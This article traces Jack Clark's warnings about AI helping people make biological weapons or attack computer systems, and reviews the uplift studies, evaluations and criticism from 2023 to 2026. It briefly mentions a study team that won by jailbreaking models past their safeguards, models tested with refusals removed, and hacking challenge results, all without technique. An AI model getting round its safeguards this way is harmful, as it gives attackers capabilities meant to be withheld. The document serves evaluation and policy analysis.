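# Jack Clark on AI-enabled biological and cyber misuse as near-term risks

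## 2023–2024: Clark's warning to the United Nations and the first uplift studies

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. Since 2023 he has argued that frontier models, the most capable general AI models of a given time, are getting close to giving real help to people who want to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. He concludes that governments should be able to test these models themselves and that rules should concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities. This concern is about misuse risk, the risk that a person uses a model to do harm. In the same talks, Clark often also raises the separate risk of accidents, where a model does something nobody intended.

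Clark studied English literature and creative writing and reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg before joining OpenAI in 2016 and co-founding Anthropic in 2021, according to Lake (2026) in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. He has written the newsletter Import AI since 2016. According to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, it has more than 100,000 readers, and he was policy director at OpenAI. In March 2026 he became Anthropic's head of public benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to publish what it learns from building its models. The Institute includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the models' abilities. Lake cites a Forbes estimate that Clark's fortune was $23.3 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it in Anthropic shares, and reports that he has pledged to give away 80%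 of it. His financial stake in Anthropic is one reason to check his claims against evidence from outside the company.

### What uplift means

Most of that evidence concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the best ordinary alternative, usually the internet. The simplest measure is the difference between two success rates. Suppose 100 people attempt a task with the internet alone, and another 100 attempt it with the internet and a model. If 20 in the first group succeed and 26 in the second, the uplift is six percentage points.

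If the same model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a written exam about the task, that score is weak evidence of uplift. The answers may be on public websites, where the internet group would find them too. Someone new to the field may also ask the model the wrong question, or fail to notice which one answer in ten is wrong.

Uplift on one task is also far from enough to produce a weapon, because an attack requires many steps to succeed. A hypothetical plan with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that raises one step to 80% raises the whole plan to 5%. If another step is practically impossible for the attacker, the total stays near zero however much the model helps elsewhere. Real steps are not independent and nobody knows the true figures, but much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about which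 steps are hard and whether a model can help with them.

### The Security Council briefing

Clark's early remarks on misuse were mostly about how little anyone knew of what AI systems could do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he wrote that neither the company nor its partners knew the extent of the model's abilities, and that "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses or harms" (quoted by Willison in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*). In a radio interview that May (New England Public Media, *Artificial intelligence can be found in many places*, 2023), he said that AI systems were improving far more quickly than anyone's ability to evaluate them. He suggested that policymakers might want companies to let outsiders attack a system before its release.

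Clark took the argument to the United Nations on 18 July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. He was one of two invited experts. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he began by saying that private companies have the computers, data and capital to build AI systems, so they will probably continue to define the technology. He then said that AI systems threaten security because they can be misused and because they are unpredictable. He thought the unpredictability was made worse by how few actors develop them.

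Clark reasoned that helpful and harmful abilities arrive together. He said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. Specialists call knowledge or abilities that serve both ends dual use. Clark spent only that one sentence on biology. He cited no experiment, gave no date or probability, and did not mention cyberattacks.

Clark spoke in most detail about what governments lacked. He told the Council that there were no standards, "or even best practices", for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, he argued, governments find it hard to write rules that hold developers to account, and companies keep an information advantage over officials. He said regulation therefore has to start from the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, while a failed approach would start with grand policy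 ideas that no measurement supports. He ended by warning that without investment in evaluation the world risked regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms steer the rules that bind them.

Clark's case for having governments test AI models does not depend on his claim about biology, because the tests might show that the danger is small or that Anthropic has exaggerated it. This makes the briefing hard to refute, but it also means Clark told the Council very little about how large the danger was.

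Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more specific a week later. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing on 25 July, he described a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic found that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, or by the summer of 2026 at the latest. He suspected that similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields.

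Events could confirm or contradict Amodei's claim, unlike Clark's, but no outsider could check the study behind it. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, and he did not mention a comparison group working with the internet alone. His proposals went further than Clark's. Both wanted investment in measurement, and Amodei named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, as the body to oversee it. He also wanted legislation requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and he accepted that this requirement might slow AI development substantially.

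### The first experiments

The comparison with the internet came six months later, from two studies that appeared within days of each other in January 2024.

The first study came from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, then graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

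The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a biology score $B$ and an operations score $O$:

$$V=\sqrt{B\times O}$$

This lowers the score of a plan that is strong in only one area. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with the first model did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with the second did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the grade the specialists called satisfactory.

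Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than what tools it had. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two of them had little experience of biology or of language models, and they finished last and third from last among the fifteen. The third was skilled at jailbreaking, that is, at wording requests so that a model's safeguards fail, and it earned the highest score of all, 5.24. After reading its chat logs and talking to its members, the researchers put its biology score down to diligent reading of published papers. (Its plan also skipped the panel discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by half a point on average, so the lead is somewhat flattering.)

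OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Each participant answered five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with GPT-4's help.

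GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. It made no clear difference to how long people took or how original their answers were. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The biologists also had a version of the model without refusals, so their larger gains could be due to that version rather than their expertise. In the RAND study, one of the two models declined many detailed questions and sent its users back to the internet, so the scores reflect that model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

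### How much a null result can show

Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but their results do not prove that there was none. A forum post linking to the second study overstated the finding in its title, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

RAND compared eight plans with four. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 1.2-point decrease to a 0.8-point increase in plan scores. The data are therefore evidence against a large benefit but compatible with a modest one. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan well short of satisfactory.

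The dispute over OpenAI's study was about its statistical correction. The researchers had made many comparisons, which makes it likely that some differences will look significant by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a p-value has to fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05. None of the differences met the corrected threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that measure alone, without the correction. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that critics had focused on this point, and added that the same differences in either study could have reached significance with many more participants. OpenAI's researchers conceded much of this. Their sample could detect only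 very large effects, and they noted that standard statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while in a test for danger a missed alarm may do far more harm.

The models of 2023 probably did not transform anyone's ability to plan a biological attack on paper, though a small or moderate benefit remained possible. Neither study tested laboratory work, and both used models that have long been superseded. RAND used systems available in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from that June. DailyAI quoted Mouton's warning that the result did not rule out future models closing the knowledge gap. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), by two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey, argued that models could already guide motivated users. Later trials tested laboratory work instead of written plans.

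### What the sceptics ask for

Sceptics of the biological warning ask its proponents to show that models supply something people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops attackers. A model that supplies only what is easy to find merely substitutes for a search engine, and even new information would not remove the main obstacle if attackers are held back by something else.

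OpenAI's researchers gave the sceptics some of their best evidence on the first point when they found dangerous biological information online, including step-by-step methods, more easily than they had expected. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that certain steps require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The two claims could both be true, since Amodei was describing particular difficult steps and OpenAI the field in general, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell without its data.

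Sceptics can support the second objection by pointing to how rare such attacks are. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 in the Global Terrorism Database over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. If the information is online and attacks are still this rare, something else must be preventing them. OpenAI's researchers thought the obstacle was more likely to be access to laboratories or expertise in fields such as virology. But a lack of knowledge can matter too. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attack to its poor understanding of the bacterium. The strength of the second objection depends on what "expertise" consists of. A model cannot provide a laboratory, but it might be able to guide someone through work that used to require years of training.

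In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the fullest sceptical case of this period in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published research on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, and found four relevant studies of language models. In the earliest, students with no scientific training questioned chatbots. The researchers warned that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had included no internet-only group for comparison. The RAND and OpenAI studies had such a group and found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but had not published enough detail to show whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies.

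Peppin and colleagues also described a chain from a malicious intention through an idea, genetic data and a living agent to its release. Access to information comes early in this chain, and they knew of no experiment linking help at that stage to success at the later ones. They reasoned similarly about specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, which they thought still required skilled users and performed unevenly. They recommended studying the whole chain and paying more attention to models built for biology than to general ones. They concluded that biological harm from AI remained "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and added that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

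The review is persuasive about the state of the evidence, but its claim that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk goes further than such small studies allow. The field was also changing at the time. Peppin and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1 model, which the company said could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, but would not enable non-experts to create one. Several of the reviewers worked at Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models and would be subject to any strict rules.

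### Clark looks back at GPT-2

Clark had already raised some of the same objections to his own views. In June 2024, Clark (2024) returned in *Import AI 375* to an episode from his years at OpenAI. In 2019 the company had built GPT-2, an early language model, but at first released only part of it because it feared people would use the full version for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many researchers thought this was marketing or naivety. The argument has not fully ended, and Fortune (2025) described a safety statement in which OpenAI came close to agreeing with those critics.

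Clark wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. They had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, though hardly anyone had OpenAI's skills and resources. They had also run too few experiments. "Strong claims demand strong evidence", he wrote, and there had been none for the claim about impersonation. He suspected that holding the model back spurred other groups to build and release their own versions. Withholding it could not have worked for long anyway, because by his rough arithmetic a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 cost a few hundred dollars five years later.

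He concluded from this that people who work on AI are often right about what will happen but bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely, and that this becomes "a big problem" when they use imagined future risks to justify action in the present. He added that governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will have in the future. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences to develop AI, a worldwide pause, burdens on openly released models and new agencies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. Amodei's request the previous summer that models be required to pass tests before release is close to the last of these proposals, though not identical.

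Clark was still confident in the idea he had taken to the Security Council, that governments should track the abilities and effects of AI systems. OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement had already asked them to do this, and he thought it worth doing however the technology turned out. He was much less sure about the rest. People, including Clark himself, were again making confident statements about the newest models, Claude 3 and GPT-4, and he asked whether they were repeating the mistakes of 2019. If models kept improving as he expected, he wrote, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", but he was not sure anyone had worked out what those would cost.

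## 2025: expert-level virology scores and Clark's testimony to Congress

In spring 2025, less than a year after Clark wrote that strong claims demand strong evidence, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and three partner institutions published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of the virologists.

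Clark (2025), in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training*, issue 410 of his newsletter, looked at how the researchers had built the test and concluded that "we should be sweating nervously". The questions came from 57 people who had or were working towards a doctorate in virology and averaged nearly six years' experience. Other experts then tried the questions with access to Google, and the researchers removed any that more than two thirds of them could answer. Clark went further in his headline, writing that the test "tells us there's probably a scaling law for bioweapon design".

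A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. In a typical one, the error $L$ falls as a power of the computation $C$ used in training, where $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$L(C)=aC^{-b}$$

To find such a law, researchers need scores from many models whose training computation they know, but Clark cited only one model's score and an average for human experts. Scores on the test rose quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that Claude had gone from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year, and hugobowne's *RSP Evaluations* gives 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. These results are good evidence of a trend over time, but not of a law relating scores to training computation.

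The bigger leap is from virology questions to "bioweapon design". The VCT tests whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Designing a weapon is a different task, and carrying out the design is another. No novices took part, so the scores do not measure uplift.

The gap between o3 and the virologists may also look larger than it is. In the version of the test that Anthropic uses, each question contains several statements, and a model must select every true one and no false ones. If a question had five statements, someone with a 74% chance of judging each one correctly would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At 85% per statement, the figure would be 44%. The researchers also removed questions that most experts found easy, and Clark mentions no similar filter for questions that were easy for models.

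Even so, the result weakened the sceptics' objection that models merely substitute for a search engine, because virologists who had a search engine scored half as much as o3.

### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches one, or once the company can no longer show that the model is sufficiently far below it. The threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In March 2025 Anthropic said that its models showed "early warning" signs but did not pose substantially elevated risks to national security. In May it used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4.

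The most direct evidence was a planning trial that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, its report on testing the models. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group using Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplift, the ratio of a Claude group's score to the internet group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

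Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the danger out, which was reasonable with groups this small. The system card gives the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those ranges are standard deviations and each group had nine members, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well above 2.8.

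The upper threshold makes less sense. Five times 25% is 125%, so if 100% is the maximum score, no model could have reached it. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a forum post, raises this objection and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic staff, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

The other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and on the other it scored 0.72. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, below the threshold of 27, while two older Claude models had each beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Still, these questions were more closely related to weapons than anything in the VCT, and the newer model did no better on them, which fits poorly with the idea of a scaling law.

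Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required the new safeguards, and that it might later remove them. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. In a fuller report on the decision, Anthropic added that some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had previously tested. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", as Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* reported. Anthropic did not present its use of ASL-3 as proof that Claude can help a novice build a weapon, though some people cite it that way.

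### What the company tests leave out

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined eight AI companies' biological evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They thought the VCT much more informative than the other common question sets because it tests practical know-how that is hard to find in print. But they were wary of inferring uplift from any written test, arguing that a high score is ambiguous, although a low one is reassuring.

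Ho and Berg's main complaint was opacity. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme for its planning trial, explained where its thresholds came from or even given the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is sensible when the subject is weapons, but they doubted that this explained all of it. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than take the companies' word. They also pointed out that companies, though usually suspected of hype, have a reason to test too little, because finding a dangerous ability means paying for more safeguards. Anthropic compared well, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any.

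Ho and Berg also found that the tests largely left out manual skill and laboratory access, the physical obstacles that sceptics care about most. The researchers weren't sure how much these obstacles matter, since many people already have laboratory access and virologists do not single out manual skill as the main barrier. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking precautions because nobody could rule the risk out.

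In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) conceded much of the point about physical work. The company called planning trials "imperfect proxies" and described biorisk as a low-probability, high-impact scenario. It disclosed a small laboratory trial from 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which led the company to suspect that unwritten laboratory skill is less of a barrier than many people think. The trial was too small and its tasks too basic to settle that, and Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

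Brent and McKelvey attacked the argument about practical skill more directly. They argued that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security, because a model can put into words much of what a determined person needs to know. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. Their evidence on AI came from conversations with three models from 2024, whose guidance they judged accurate, but they did not test whether a novice could use it.

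### The testimony on DeepSeek

Clark raised the subject in Congress on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called AI "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem". Proliferation is the spread of dangerous abilities to more people. He described AI this way because people can misuse AI systems to harm national security and because the systems can do things their makers never intended.

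Clark explained misuse almost as he had in 2023, saying that "a good biologist can also make biological weapons". This time he also drew a contrast with China, saying that Anthropic had found testing and controls could reduce the risk in its own models, while Chinese models posed the same risks without the controls.

He supported this with Anthropic's tests of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025 and updated in May as R1-0528. On a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the update raised R1's score from about 17 to 22 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. On the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, however, R1 beat the newest Claude models, and all the models beat human experts.

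The gap was smaller in hacking. Anthropic tested the models on ten difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. The updated R1 solved three of them every time, and it solved another, which the original R1 had always failed, about 40% of the time. It still solved the challenges about 20% less often than Sonnet 4, and a Claude model from October 2024 beat it on six of the ten. These challenges are much simpler than a real attack. In March, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not complete an attack by itself on a simulated network of about 50 computers, though it could when researchers gave it specialised tools.

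Clark compared how often R1-0528 and two Claude 4 models refused questions about biological weapons. Anthropic gave the models 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4, while the Claude models refused 13 and 12, which was still only about half. Clark described 50% as the expected threshold for such content, but he did not say where the figure came from or whether the separate ASL-3 classifiers had been switched on.

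Representative Haley Stevens later said in a written question to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" requests that R1 would answer, a stronger contrast than his numbers support. In his written answers of 10 September, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the counts of 4, 13 and 12 but did not correct her.

In the same answer he said that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", which is important for interpreting the June testimony. R1 would answer almost anything but did poorly on the pathogen evaluations. Sonnet 4 did far better on them and refused about half of the dangerous questions, and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3 safeguards because it judged the model to be below the threshold. The concern was a model as capable as Sonnet 4 that refused as rarely as R1, and Clark had not shown that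 any such model had been released.

Clark's argument was mainly about future models. He estimated that R1 was about six months behind the American frontier, and anyone can download it and run it without DeepSeek's supervision. If a Chinese developer reached the level of Opus 4 and released the model in the same way, attackers could use that ability without having to get past Anthropic's classifiers. On this reasoning, safeguards at American companies delay misuse, perhaps not for long. Clark's first recommendation was therefore stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow its developers down. Such controls would not stop someone from getting around an American model's safeguards, and they would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

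### What Clark asked the government to build

Clark's other answer to misuse was government testing of AI models, which he had also recommended to the Security Council in 2023. By now he could name the institution he wanted to do it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI is part of the measurement agency NIST. Anthropic had signed a voluntary agreement with it in August 2024 that let the government test Claude models before and after release but left release decisions to the company.

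In his September answers, Clark asked Congress to make CAISI permanent by law and to pay for staff who understand both national security and AI. He also wanted the government to widen access to classified computing, so that testers could examine powerful models without exposing their methods. He wrote that CAISI should test all frontier models, whether foreign or domestic, open or proprietary.

Clark wanted the tests to stay confidential, and used R1 as an example of why. Some public evaluations had suggested that the updated model was close to the frontier, but Anthropic's private ones put it well behind. Developers can train towards a test they have seen, so a published test gradually loses its value. But if the questions and marking schemes are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the tests, which is the problem Ho and Berg had identified in the companies' own evaluations. Clark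 in effect replied that people would have better grounds to trust a government body. Anthropic's expertise in national security was "limited relative to the federal government", he wrote, and the country needed tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate. Officials who know what real weapons programmes have struggled with can also write better questions than a company without that knowledge.

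### Too little alarm, or too much

Some of Clark's critics thought he had been far too gentle. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the June hearing in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and accused Clark of "holding back key information" that Congress needed. He meant mostly the risks of mass unemployment and of AI systems escaping human control, and much less biological weapons. But he also criticized Clark's answer about testing. A representative noted that CAISI's tests were voluntary and asked whether there should be some minimum requirement for outside verification. Clark replied that "it's too early", because government and industry first had to design and agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Mowshowitz thought the right answer was "yes", since Congress could start building a mandatory system before anyone had settled the details.

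Clark's answer was consistent with his 2024 doubts about licences and new regulators, but it is harder to reconcile with his forecast at the same hearing that "powerful AI" could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. If the tests took a year to design and the debate about making them compulsory began only afterwards, any law would probably come after the systems it was meant for. Anthropic returned to the question with legislative proposals in 2026.

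In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was replying to a post by Clark that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

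That phrase comes from *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech that Clark (2025) had published the day before. In it, he feared systems that show signs of awareness, pursue goals nobody intended and begin to help design their successors. He hardly discussed misuse, mentioning bioweapons and cyberweapons once, in a list of things that experts should spend less time talking about so that they could listen to the public's worries. His policy proposal was that the public should force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models.

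A later item in the same newsletter gave Sacks stronger grounds for criticism. Clark described a study in which researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, and found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some of the new versions, even after an update. Clark wrote in his headline that AI systems "can make bioweapons" that evade screening, but he acknowledged in the text that the researchers had made none of the proteins. The study exposed a weakness in the screening but did not produce a weapon. Clark's headline was more alarming than the study, as it had been with the "scaling law" in the spring.

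The charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess. Clark himself had warned the Security Council about it, and in 2025 he asked Congress for a permanent testing centre, voluntary agreements and chip controls, which would have cost American start-ups little. But Sacks was complaining about state laws. Clark had told the June hearing that he wanted a single federal framework, but that blocking state laws before one existed would leave a vacuum. A company can hold that view out of concern for safety or because it can afford lawyers that smaller rivals can't, and outsiders can't tell which from the position alone.

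Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied for the company a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), stressing its work with the government and saying that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics". Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

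## 2026: two kinds of trial disagree about biological uplift

The dispute over Anthropic's motives did not settle whether its warnings about biology were right. In February 2026, two research groups published experiments on that question eight days apart. Both compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models helped novices a great deal with problems on a computer but made little measurable difference to their work in a laboratory.

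### Biology problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on computer-based ("in silico") biology problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Scale AI or at SecureBio. Ten participants with no scientific background answered mainly written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

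Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is only about 3.5 times. The likely explanation is that 4.16 is a ratio of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With the rounded figures, that ratio is:

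$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95}\approx 3.9$$

The effect is large by either measure, though novices with models still got most answers wrong.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist.

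Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices were evidently asking poor questions or rejecting good answers, so someone more skilled with the same models might gain more.

Models helped novices on every set except a long virology design task, where they scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the most important published paper, which left less for a model to find. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. This result is the hardest to interpret, which is unfortunate because the task was the closest to building a dangerous agent.

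### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

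Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site reported these completion rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
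| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row was the main measure, and it counts only 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models completed it about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21.

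They then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models of that summer provided a very large benefit.

Records of how participants used the models help explain the small effect. In molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants with access to the models thought less of them by the end of the trial, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image of their work, and heavier users did no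 better at cell culture than lighter ones.

The trial partly supports sceptics who had argued that physical skill holds attackers back. But more than half the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. This fits what Anthropic suspected after its small trial in 2024. The novices struggled much more with cloning, where they had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the hands-on work.

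The result surprised experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), who had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that the experts and superforecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely if a future trial found that models made success five times as likely.

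### How both results can be true

The earlier hypothetical plan, with five independent steps that each have a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each step's chance to 60%, the plan succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), or about two and a half times as often. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, only about 2 would be expected to finish without the model and about 6 with it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to it about 14% of the time. If it did help this much, the group using it would still have no more finishers than the other group in about 13% of trials.

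Hong and colleagues had much the same problem. They calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

However, the real tasks were not independent. Multiplying the completion rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% with models and 1% without, well below the 5% and 7%, respectively, who finished. Capable people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. Small gains therefore compound less than they do in the example.

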